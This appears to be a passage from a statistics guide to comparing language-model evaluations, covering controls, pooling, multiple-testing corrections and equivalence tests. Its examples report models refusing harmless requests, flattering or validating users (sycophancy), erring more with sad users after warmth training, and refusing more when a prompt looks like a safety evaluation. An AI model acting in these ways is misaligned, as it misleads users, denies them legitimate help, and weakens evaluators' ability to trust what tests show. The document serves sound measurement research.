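For this reason, *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of refusals by models that process images, reports separately for each model the effect of moving an instruction. Researchers who need an average should also publish the individual effects and an estimate of τ, the standard deviation of the true effects. They can estimate τ by subtracting the sampling variance from the observed variance and taking the square root. If the measured effects have a standard deviation of 1.6 points and each has a standard error of 0.55, then τ is √(1.6² − 0.55²), or 1.5 points.

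One model's answers can even move in both directions. Guo and Cui therefore measured the average size of the change under pressure as well as its direction. In Gemma3-12B, an instruction to resist pressure lowered the directional effect by 9.0 points (1.9 to 19.3) but raised the average size of the change by 6.7 points (0.8 to 16.6). The instruction had made Gemma's answers move more under pressure, partly away from what the user wanted, so anyone who measured only the direction could have concluded that it worked.

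### Separating changes in the model from changes in the test

A difference between two models may come from the settings they ran under. Guo and Cui first compared Llama and Qwen3-8B with each model's own settings, then gave both the same temperature, the same two limits on word choice and the same random seeds, with extended reasoning switched off. With each model's own settings, Qwen responded more to evidence than Llama did in all three answer formats. With matched settings, this difference shrank for probabilities and choices and reversed for recommended actions. The difference in how the models responded to pressure grew, most clearly for probabilities. The size of these changes is uncertain because the check used only 12 prompt families.

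Matched settings are right for comparing the models themselves, but predicting what a product's users will see requires that product's normal settings. Models can differ in consistency even when their settings match. With the same settings, Qwen and Gemma each made the same choice in all three runs in about 98% of test conditions, while Llama did so in 49%. Llama therefore needs more repeated runs to reach the same precision.

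The control prompt can change a result as much as the settings do. Guo and Cui measured the effect of pressure by comparing a prompt in which a clinic director demands a prescription with two controls. In one, the director asks the panel to record whatever the materials support. In the other, the director only asks to hear the final decision. The table shows the estimated effect of pressure on Qwen, on a scale from −1 to 1, where positive values mean that Qwen gave way to the pressure.

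| Answer format | Control that encourages use of the evidence | Inert control |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | −0.130 (−0.205 to −0.066) | 0.082 (0.012 to 0.150) |
| Action | −0.039 (−0.125 to 0.046) | 0.259 (0.156 to 0.355) |

For choices, both intervals exclude zero but have opposite signs, although the model and the pressure prompt are the same. The control that encourages use of the evidence had an effect of its own, so subtracting it removed more than the background. The researchers rightly used the inert control for the rest of the study. Before running an experiment, it makes sense to check that a supposedly neutral prompt has no effect compared with a plainer one.

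The response format can also matter. When the prompt explained which proposition the answer referred to, the effect of evidence on Gemma's answers about negated propositions changed from negative to clearly positive. An analyst comparing results from the two formats would have found a large difference even though the model was the same.

### Developer access, consumer websites and evaluation framing

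Most researchers test models through an API, which lets their programs send prompts, while the public mostly uses websites and apps. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four models both ways and collected 57,000 responses. They used Reddit posts about personal conflicts and measured four behaviours, including softened criticism and unwarranted validation. The table combines the four behaviours.

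| Model | API | Website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

The websites add system prompts and other features that researchers can't control, and the study can't show which of them made website results differ from API results. This difference varies between models, so no fixed correction can turn API results into website results. Through the API, DeepSeek was nearly 5 points more sycophantic than ChatGPT, but on the websites it was 21 points less sycophantic.

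The largest difference was for moral sycophancy, which Klem and Peters define as telling both sides of the same conflict that they are not at fault. DeepSeek did this in 82.3% of conflicts through the API and 43.0% on its website. They suggest that the website version is more principled, but it may just be harsher, since a system that blamed everyone would score zero on this measure.

A model's behaviour may also depend on whether a prompt looks like a test. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, gave models 20 tasks, each in two wordings. Each wording appeared with three short introductions, which described the task as part of an internal safety evaluation, as a message from a user in a live interaction, or as a standalone request. They collected seven responses to each version, or 840 per model, from the tuned OLMo-3-7B and the base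 model it was trained from.

| Introduction | Base model refuses | Tuned model refuses | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25.7% | 59.3% | 33.6 |
| Live user | 36.4% | 55.0% | 18.6 |
| Standalone request | 25.7% | 47.5% | 21.8 |

Changing a single sentence of the prompt shifts the estimated effect of tuning on refusals by 15 points. The tuned model refused 11.8 points more when the introduction described an evaluation than when the request stood alone (p = 0.007). The difference between the evaluation and live-user versions was smaller and not significant. The other four tuned models refused about 7 to 20 points more with the live-user introduction than with the evaluation one.

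These results are preliminary. With only 20 tasks, a few unusual ones can shift the averages, and Burnat and Davidson estimate that reliably comparing refusals between the evaluation and live-user versions would take 884 tasks. When they used a second judge that looks for unsafe content instead of refusals, most of the differences between models were no longer statistically significant. The introduction also mentions safety, so the models may have reacted to that word rather than to being tested. The practical lesson for comparing two versions of a model is to use the same introduction for both, and to repeat part of the comparison with a different introduction.

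### Testing the same model twice

In a null comparison, researchers run the whole procedure on two copies of the same model, so any difference they measure must come from the procedure. How much of the process they repeat depends on which kind of noise they want to measure.

| What they repeat | What stays the same | Noise they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring by the judge | Responses | The judge's inconsistency |
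| Responses and scoring | Model, prompts and settings | Response randomness and the judge |
| Training, responses and scoring | Training recipe, data and prompts | Training seeds, response randomness and the judge |

Klem and Peters submitted every prompt three times in their website tests, which provides a null comparison. DeepSeek's website rate of accepting the user's framing of a conflict was 0.1 points below its API rate in one run and 1.8 points above it in the next. Both calculations used the same API responses, so the website rate had changed by 1.9 points on the same 1,000 prompts. Gemini's rate varied by 2.2 points between runs.

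Swings of this size are normal for such a noisy measure. Across all four models, the three framing labels were unanimous for 73.5% of prompts. When three yes-or-no labels are not unanimous, two of the three pairs disagree, so any two runs disagreed on about 18% of prompts. The difference between two runs of the same system therefore has a standard error of √(0.18/1,000), or 1.3 points. The differences of 20 points or more between website and API are too large for this noise to explain, but the study couldn't have confirmed a one-point difference in framing.

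Setting the temperature to zero reduces this noise but doesn't eliminate it, because rounding errors can still change which word a model picks. These errors can vary with the number of other requests a server is processing at the same time. One changed word can alter everything after it, and this has more chances to happen in a long response than in a one-word answer.

When Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged Llama model, 1.3% of the results changed. At that rate, two runs on 2,000 prompts would disagree on 26 of them. If the changes are equally likely in both directions, the standard error of the difference is √26/2,000, or 0.25 percentage points, so chance alone would often produce a difference of up to half a point. With other hardware or software, they found a rate of 2.8%, which raises that half point to about 0.7 points.

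A paired test already allows for such changes if they are random. They bias the comparison if researchers run the old model on one type of server and the new one on another, and the difference between servers shifts results in one direction. Running both models on the same system and alternating their prompts protects against this bias and against changes in the service during the day.

Repeated null comparisons also test whether the standard errors are right. If they are, about 5% of the comparisons should have a p-value below 0.05. Among 20 independent comparisons, one such result is normal. Four or more would occur less than 2% of the time, so they suggest that the analysis does not account for some dependence, such as correlation between responses to related prompts. Comparisons that reuse the same responses are not independent, so a single large set of runs may contain fewer useful tests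 than it seems to.

Another kind of null comparison changes the prompt in a way that should not matter. In the prisoner's dilemma study, Han and colleagues chose to rescale the penalties because game theory predicts that this will have no effect, whereas a new persona or tone could reasonably change behaviour. They note that the prediction applies only if the models' preferences depend on nothing but the stated penalties. For refusals, researchers could rename the characters in a request or reformat it. If either change shifts the difference between two models by a point, a one-point difference on the original wording isn't reliable.

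### Source, calibration and confirmation cohorts

Choosing models, filters, controls and settings gives researchers many opportunities to pick whatever makes a difference appear. They can protect themselves by dividing their material into three cohorts before they start:

- The source cohort is for exploring. Researchers use it to look for behaviours that might differ, write prompts and tune the classifier.
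- The calibration cohort is for adjusting the procedure to new cases. It provides estimates of the classifier's error rates and of the variances that determine the sample size.
- The confirmation cohort stays unused until the prompts, filters, settings and analysis are final.

The division into cohorts has to follow the unit of replication. For a claim about a training method, models that share a base model belong in the same cohort, because otherwise the confirmation would partly repeat what the researchers had already seen. All paraphrases of one scenario belong in the same cohort for the same reason. If every cohort used the same prompts, the study could confirm the result for new models but not for new prompts.

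With 30 unrelated starting models, researchers might use 6 as the source cohort, 4 for calibration and 20 for confirmation. Detecting an average effect of one point takes about 20 models if τ, the standard deviation of effects across models, is 1.5 points. But four calibration models give only a very rough estimate of τ. If the estimate is 1.5, the 95% interval for the true value runs from 0.8 to 5.6. Including the six source models could narrow the interval to between 1.0 and 2.7, although exploration may have distorted their results. It is safer to plan for a τ well above the estimate.

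Prompt families chosen in advance can independently confirm a result only if they were left out of the analysis that produced it. Guo and Cui selected 12 of their 36 prompt families before seeing any results, with one from each subject area and equal numbers for and against the proposition. This prevented them from picking convenient families for their extra checks on settings and instructions. But the main analysis of all 36 families included these 12, so they can't independently confirm its results.

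Researchers may still need human labels for some of the confirmation models' responses, since a classifier that works on the calibration cohort can fail on those models. Adding these labels doesn't invalidate the confirmation if the researchers decide beforehand how many responses people will label and how to use the labels in the calculation. Researchers who have only two checkpoints can divide their prompts into the same three cohorts, but a successful confirmation then applies only to those two checkpoints.

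## Combining evaluations and confirming a finding

Developers usually compare two versions of a model on an evaluation suite, which is a set of evaluations run together on the same models. A suite can reveal a difference that is too small for any one of its evaluations to detect, but running more evaluations also makes it more likely that at least one will show a false difference by chance.

### Adding up inconclusive results

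Suppose eight independent evaluations each find that model A refuses 0.5 percentage points more often than model B, with a standard error of 0.45 points. Each has a z-score of 1.1 and a p-value of 0.27, so none is statistically significant on its own. But the average of the eight differences has a standard error of 0.45/√8 = 0.16 points, which gives a z-score of 3.1 and a p-value of 0.002.

This is the simplest case of fixed-effect pooling, which gives more weight to more precise evaluations. If evaluation *i* finds a difference *dᵢ* with a standard error *sᵢ*, the pooled difference and its standard error are

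*d* = Σ(*dᵢ*/*sᵢ*²) / Σ(1/*sᵢ*²) and SE = 1/√Σ(1/*sᵢ*²)

The method assumes that the true difference is the same in every evaluation. If it isn't, the result still describes a weighted average over these eight evaluations, but it is a poor predictor of the difference in a ninth.

A hierarchical model drops this assumption and treats the true differences as draws from a distribution with standard deviation τ. The average then has a standard error of √((τ² + *s*²)/8). If τ is 0.5 points, the standard error rises to 0.24 and the z-score falls to 2.1. Eight results give only a rough estimate of τ, and allowing for that raises the p-value to about 0.07. The suite would then be good evidence that A refuses more on these eight evaluations, but weaker evidence that it refuses more harmless requests in general.

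A hierarchical model also moves the estimate for each evaluation towards the average of the suite. With the same numbers, an evaluation that measured 1.5 points would get an estimate of about 1.05. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) recommends such models when some tasks have far fewer questions than others. In its three-task example, an ordinary bootstrap interval for the difference between two models runs from −5.9 to 1.0 points, largely because one task is so small. The hierarchical model reduces this noise by using prior information about how models perform on such tasks, so the improvement depends on that information being right.

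### Three ways to combine significance tests

Kübler and colleagues' study of cheaper model versions offers three ways to turn several McNemar tests into one p-value:

- The pooled test adds up the discordant pairs from all benchmarks and applies a single McNemar test to the totals.
- The max-drop test computes *z* = (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*) for each benchmark and takes the largest value. A simulation then shows how often coin tosses would produce a maximum at least that large.
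- Fisher's method combines the separate p-values into −2 Σ ln *pᵢ*. If no benchmark differs, this follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per benchmark.

The three can disagree. The table shows how many questions an 8-billion-parameter Llama model newly got wrong and newly got right when its weights were stored with 8 bits.

| Benchmark | Questions | Newly wrong | Newly right |
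|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 5,761 | 79 | 83 |
| GPQA | 1,192 | 17 | 4 |
| IFEval | 541 | 30 | 26 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 303 | 270 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 138 | 163 |
| MuSR | 756 | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 25,282 | 577 | 549 |

The pooled test gives a p-value of 0.21, because the totals are nearly even. The max-drop test and Fisher's method both give about 0.013, mainly because of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. That is enough for Kübler and colleagues to flag this version, but the evidence is weak, since they tested six compressed versions of this model and each had three chances to be flagged.

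In their simulations, the pooled test had the most power when scores fell slightly on every benchmark, and the max-drop test had the most when they fell on only one. Fisher's method came between them in both cases. The pooled test also has the advantage of giving the same result when a benchmark is split into subtasks. But it weights benchmarks by size, and MMLU-Pro supplies 48% of the questions here.

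A significant result from the max-drop test or Fisher's method means at least one benchmark changed, which is a weaker claim than saying the average changed. With two-sided p-values, Fisher's method can give a significant result when scores rise on one evaluation and fall on another. For a general claim that A refuses more than B, the pooled difference and its confidence interval are more useful.

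### When pooling misleads

The z-score of 3.1 depends on the eight evaluations being independent. If they share prompts or scenarios, their errors are correlated, and the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 7ρ), where ρ is the average correlation. A correlation of 0.2 reduces the z-score to 2.0. Removing duplicate prompts helps, and so does clustering related prompts across the whole suite instead of within each evaluation.

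A shared judge is more dangerous because it can bias every evaluation in the same direction. Suppose A and B have the same true refusal rate, but the judge's specificity is half a percentage point lower on A's responses. A then appears to refuse almost half a point more in all eight evaluations, and pooling them produces a z-score of about 3 from this error alone. Suites often have this weakness because, as *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) points out, evaluation tasks commonly use the same automated scoring procedure. That paper uses the shared procedure to make estimates more efficient and human labels to keep them valid.

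*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, re-examines a claim based on 25 models and one shared set of questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) had turned 100 school mathematics questions into templates and filled them with new numbers to make 50 new versions of the set. They reported that 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the original questions than their average on the new versions, often by more than one standard deviation. One standard deviation is a lenient threshold, because chance alone puts a score that far above the average about 16% of the time. The 25 results are also not independent, because every model answered the same original questions. If those happened to be slightly easier, every model would seem to decline.

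The post gives a reason to think the original questions were easier. In one template, the original question is about 62 toys, but the new versions use between 100 and 500. The bloggers estimated that larger numbers alone would lower the accuracy of one small model, Phi-3.5-mini, by 4.5 points on this template. The model's reported drop across all templates was 5.9 points. One template isn't enough to tell how much of the overall drop larger numbers caused. Adding more models to the comparison wouldn't have revealed the problem.

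Small evaluations often have error bars that are too narrow, so fixed-effect pooling gives them too much weight. In the extreme case, two models agree on every prompt of a small test, the estimated standard error is zero, and the test gets infinite weight. Adding up the discordant pairs across evaluations or fitting a hierarchical model to the counts avoids this problem.

Pooling evaluations makes sense only when they measure the same behaviour. If retraining raises refusals by half a point and lowers sycophancy by half a point, the average change is zero, even though both changes may matter. Even two refusal tests may not belong together if one uses medical questions and the other uses requests for violent fiction. Researchers should therefore decide which evaluations to pool before they see the results.

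### The price of many tests

When two models don't differ at all, each test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of a false positive. Across 40 independent tests, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%

and the expected number is two. A developer who runs 40 evaluations and announces the significant ones will almost always have something to announce.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, here 0.05/40 = 0.00125. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5% but makes small differences harder to detect. In the running example, a single evaluation would need about 6,600 prompts instead of 3,130 to detect a one-point difference with 80% power.

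Sture Holm's 1979 method gives the same protection with more power. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first one above its threshold. The results before that point are declared significant. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg's 1995 method is less strict. It finds the largest p-value that is no greater than 0.05 × *j*/*m*, where *j* is its position in the sorted list, and declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant. This limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant.

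In a made-up suite of ten evaluations, six have p-values below 0.05 and the other four are above 0.2.

| p-value | Holm's limit | Benjamini and Hochberg's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 0.004 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 0.006 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 0.012 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 0.018 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 0.034 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |

Holm's method accepts the first three results, and Benjamini and Hochberg's accepts the first five. Holm's is better for a final claim, where one false positive would be a serious problem. Benjamini and Hochberg's suits a search for behaviours to investigate further, since a later test can remove the false positives. Holm's method works however the tests are related, while Benjamini and Hochberg's original guarantee requires the tests to be independent or to have certain kinds of positive dependence.

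### Corrections in the warmth-training study

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models to write more warmly and compared each with its original version. They used four question sets under 18 conditions, such as the user expressing sadness or believing a wrong answer, for a total of 72 comparisons per model. If warmth had no effect, about four of the 72 would be significant by chance. They used exact McNemar tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

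Warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. As a control, the researchers trained two models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones, and the difference was significant in around 90% of conditions after the correction, which is too many for chance to explain.

Testing under a range of conditions was also important. Llama-8B's accuracy on the plain questions fell by only 0.25 points after warmth training, so someone who tested only those questions might have concluded that the training was harmless. When the user was sad and believed a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 15 points.

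However, there is less independent evidence than the roughly 440,000 analysed responses suggest, because they came from only 1,625 questions repeated in different conditions. GPT-4o scored all the answers. In a sample of 235, it agreed with one human rater on 90% and with the other on 86%. That sample is too small to rule out a difference of a few points between its error rates on warm and ordinary writing. This uncertainty probably doesn't undermine an average effect of seven points, but it would make an effect of one point unreliable.

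### Looking at the results early

Checking the results repeatedly is another form of multiple testing. If an analyst tests after each fifth of the prompts and stops as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05, the false-positive rate is about 14%. With twenty equally spaced checks, it is about 25%. Researchers who plan five checks in advance can keep the rate at 5% by requiring a p-value below 0.016 at each one.

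Anytime-valid tests let the analyst check the results after every response. One version works like a series of bets. The analyst starts with one unit of money and bets a fixed fraction λ of the current total on each discordant pair, predicting that A is the model that refused. A correct bet multiplies the money by 1 + λ, and a wrong one multiplies it by 1 − λ. If the two models have the same refusal rate, these are fair bets, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The analyst can therefore stop and declare a difference as soon as the money reaches 20 units.

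This freedom has a price. In the running example, only A refuses 50 prompts and only B refuses 30. The best fraction, known only with hindsight, is 0.25, which leaves the analyst with

1.25⁵⁰ × 0.75³⁰ = 12.5

units at the end. That falls short of 20, although the ordinary McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.025. The price can be smaller with better methods. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) uses results from 395 models to build rankings that remain valid under constant monitoring. At a look planned in advance, its method trailed a fixed-sample competitor by four percentage points on one of six benchmarks.

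Betting tests, like other tests, must also account for dependence between related prompts. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) bets on whole episodes instead of the correlated pairs within them, and warns that shuffling the pairs doesn't remove the dependence. In a refusal test with five paraphrases per scenario, the analyst should bet on whole scenarios rather than individual paraphrases.

Early stopping saves the most items when the models' scores are far apart. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, notes that comparing models with similar scores may take almost all of the items. For a one-point difference, the main benefit of a sequential test is that the analyst can check the results as they arrive without invalidating them.

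### Why significant small effects are exaggerated

Significant results from low-powered tests tend to exaggerate the true difference, and the exaggeration grows as the number of prompts falls. The table shows this for the running example if the true difference is one point.

| Prompts | Power | Smallest significant difference (points) | Average significant estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20% | 1.75 | 2.2 |
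| 1,000 | 35% | 1.24 | 1.7 |
| 2,000 | 61% | 0.88 | 1.3 |
| 3,130 | 80% | 0.70 | 1.1 |

In 2014, Andrew Gelman and John Carlin defined the exaggeration ratio as the expected size of a significant estimate divided by the size of the true effect. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) explains that this ratio depends only on how large the true effect is compared with the standard error, so it falls as power rises. At 13% power, the ratio is about 2.9. In Gelman and Carlin's example with 6% power, reported in *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026), significant estimates are on average 9.7 times the size of the true effect, and 24% have the wrong sign.

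A significant result from a small study can exaggerate the true effect, but people sometimes take it as evidence that the effect must be strong. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) illustrates this fallacy with an example in which the true effect is 0.20 standard deviations and a study with 13% power can call an estimate significant only above 0.49. Gelman and Carlin recommend starting from a plausible true effect, based on evidence outside the study, and calculating how misleading a significant result would be. Card and colleagues do this by simulation for comparisons of language models. They find that exaggeration and sign errors also increase when two models agree on fewer items.

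If an estimate is exaggerated, a study planned from it may be too small to confirm the difference. A researcher who expects a difference of 2.2 points would calculate that about 650 new prompts give 80% power. If the true difference is one point, the power is only about 25%. The study will then probably fail to detect the difference, and people may conclude that it never existed.

Shrinking the estimate towards zero before using it can partly correct the exaggeration. If earlier retraining runs typically changed refusal rates by about one point in either direction, a measured difference of 2.2 points on 500 prompts shrinks to about 1.2. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) warns that a badly calibrated prior can leave the exaggeration in place or make it worse. It also notes that low-powered experiments that stop early tend to overestimate effects, so a valid sequential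 test doesn't guarantee an unbiased estimate.

### Steering pilots that failed at scale

In *Can Reasoning Models Think Their Way Out of Sycophancy?*, haliseker tested two small reasoning models for sycophancy by asking them yes-or-no questions about 52 moral dilemmas and then expressing the opposite opinion. One model changed its answer 31% of the time and the other 12%. haliseker tried to reduce the sycophancy with five methods that alter a model's activations or weights.

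In pilots with about 15 to 29 cases, each method seemed to have a large effect on sycophancy. With about 130 cases, the large effects disappeared, and most of the methods increased sycophancy. The best two reduced it by 5 to 7 percentage points, which was not significant.

With 20 independent cases per condition and a base rate of 31%, the standard error of a difference in the pilots was about 15 points, so any significant effect had to appear as a change of nearly 30 points or more. The larger tests had 130 cases per condition, which gives a standard error of about 6 points if the cases are independent, but they can't all be, because there were only 52 dilemmas. haliseker calls the pilot effects artifacts, which is fair for the dramatic ones, but these tests could neither confirm nor rule out a real reduction of 5 points.

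### Confirmation on unused items

A researcher who finds a small difference among many evaluations should test it again on items or models kept back for confirmation. The hypothesis has to be specific enough for the test to contradict it. "The new model behaves differently" is too vague, but "B refuses fewer harmless requests than A on prompts from this pool" specifies the behaviour, the direction and the population.

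A confirmation round also reduces the number of extra prompts needed to correct for multiple tests. Suppose a first round of 40 evaluations suggests three differences worth pursuing. If the second round uses only new items, the correction has to cover three tests instead of 40. Even with the Bonferroni correction, each test then needs about a third more prompts than a single uncorrected test, instead of more than twice as many.

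The first estimate is probably too large, so the confirmation should be able to detect a smaller difference. In the running example, a researcher might plan for 0.7 points instead of the observed one point. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 6,400 new prompts. A one-sided test is legitimate because the direction is now fixed, and it takes about 5,000.

New prompts do not remove a classifier's bias, so the confirmation also needs a second source of labels that is likely to make different errors. Researchers can use human labels, or a judge from another model family after checking it on both models' responses.

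Pre-registration, which means publishing the analysis plan before running the models, can protect the analysis from researchers' later choices. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, pre-registered a protocol that tests whether language models treat Iraq's regional and religious communities alike, partly by comparing refusals of matched requests. One of their four hypotheses is that models refuse requests in Iraqi Arabic more often than the same requests in standard Arabic. For each hypothesis, the plan specifies the test, any predicted direction, and the group of tests to which Holm's correction applies. It also sets rules for excluding data and requires a public record of any deviation.

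At least half of the instances built from the prompt templates stay unpublished so developers can't train on them. The pilot doesn't use automatic judges to score value-laden responses. Each model goes through the whole procedure twice, and a hypothesis counts as supported only if the corrected test is significant both times. The second run uses the same prompts, so repeating the procedure protects against chance in the responses but not against an unlucky choice of prompts.

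Qistas is a good example of procedure, but it would miss small differences. Its refusal test has 50 pairs of requests. If models treat 30% of the pairs differently, the test reaches 80% power only when about 84% of those pairs differ in the same direction, a 20-percentage-point difference in refusal rates. Alseelawi and Aljumaily state this limit and promise to report the smallest detectable effect next to any negative result.

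No models have been tested yet, but a trial review of 58 items shows why researchers should check prompts before freezing a plan. The first reviewer found faults in 24 of 25 groups of items, which pre-registration would have locked in. Three prompts asked the model to be balanced or to treat both sides with equal depth, which was the behaviour the test was supposed to observe.

### Showing that no meaningful difference remains

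A non-significant result doesn't show that two models behave the same. To claim that they are equivalent, researchers have to choose a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore, and show that the true difference is smaller.

The standard method for showing that two models are equivalent within a margin *m* is a pair of one-sided tests (TOST). One test has to reject a true difference of −*m* or lower, and the other has to reject a difference of +*m* or higher. With both tests at the 5% level, this is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between −*m* and +*m*. In the running example, that interval runs from 0.27 to 1.73 points, so the models count as equivalent within two points but not within one, even though their difference is statistically significant.

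*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None of the claims used a numerical margin set in advance, and the item-by-item results needed to check them were not released for any of them. Singh considers the claims insufficiently supported but does not call any of them false.

Singh gives a formula for the number of items that such a claim needs:

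*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *p*_d / *m*²

where *p*_d is the share of items on which the models disagree. It is meant to give 80% power when the true difference is zero. But in that case the measured difference can stray too far in either direction, and the formula gives only about 60% power. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 corrects this and increases the number of items by 39%. In one of Singh's examples, two compressed versions of a model disagree on 17.7% of mathematics questions. Certifying them as equivalent within two points would take about 3,780 questions instead of the stated 2,730, and Singh had 1,000.

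With the 4% disagreement of the running example, the corrected formula gives these numbers:

| Margin (points) | Prompts for 80% power if the models are truly equal |
|---|---|
| 2 | 860 |
| 1 | 3,430 |
| 0.5 | 13,700 |
| 0.1 | 343,000 |

If the true difference is 0.3 points, a margin of one point requires about 5,000 prompts instead of 3,430, because the true difference is closer to the margin.

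A wide margin makes equivalence easy to show, but the result then reveals little about small differences. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, uses a margin of ten points. Four models had significant differences between the two languages, of up to 4.8 points, yet all counted as equivalent. A ten-point margin may be reasonable for checking whether puzzles are similarly difficult, but in a refusal test it would hide almost every difference discussed here.

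The margin should depend on the consequences of a difference. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) justifies its five-point margin by noting that the gap between its top group of models and the next is 30 to 48 points, and it repeats the tests with margins of three and seven. This reasoning is transparent, but a large gap between groups doesn't make a five-point difference harmless. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) makes a worse choice, because its five-point margin is as large as the effect it is meant to rule out, as the paper concedes. Its test also uses only three averages per condition. The researchers had results for 5,000 individual items but had not kept the links between conditions that a paired test needs.

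Two models can also have equal rates but behave differently. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In 145 of them the two versions had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different items right. Similarly, two models that each refuse 4% of harmless requests may refuse different ones. Supporting a claim that nothing has changed for users therefore requires both the difference in rates and the number of discordant pairs, which are items where the two models' results differ.

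For residual behaviour, usually only one direction matters. A developer who wants to show that a repaired model is no more sycophantic than an acceptable reference model needs only the test against +*m*. Singh's original formula is correct for this case and gives about 2,470 prompts for a one-point margin with 4% disagreement.

Equivalence is harder to show across a whole suite. A claim that every evaluation stays within its margin requires every one to pass. No correction for multiple tests is needed, because a single failure defeats the claim, but power drops quickly as evaluations are added. Eight independent evaluations with 80% power each would all pass only 17% of the time, even if the two models were identical. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 97% power in each evaluation. A test of the pooled difference needs far fewer prompts, but it can pass while two evaluations move in opposite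 directions, so it supports only a claim about the average.
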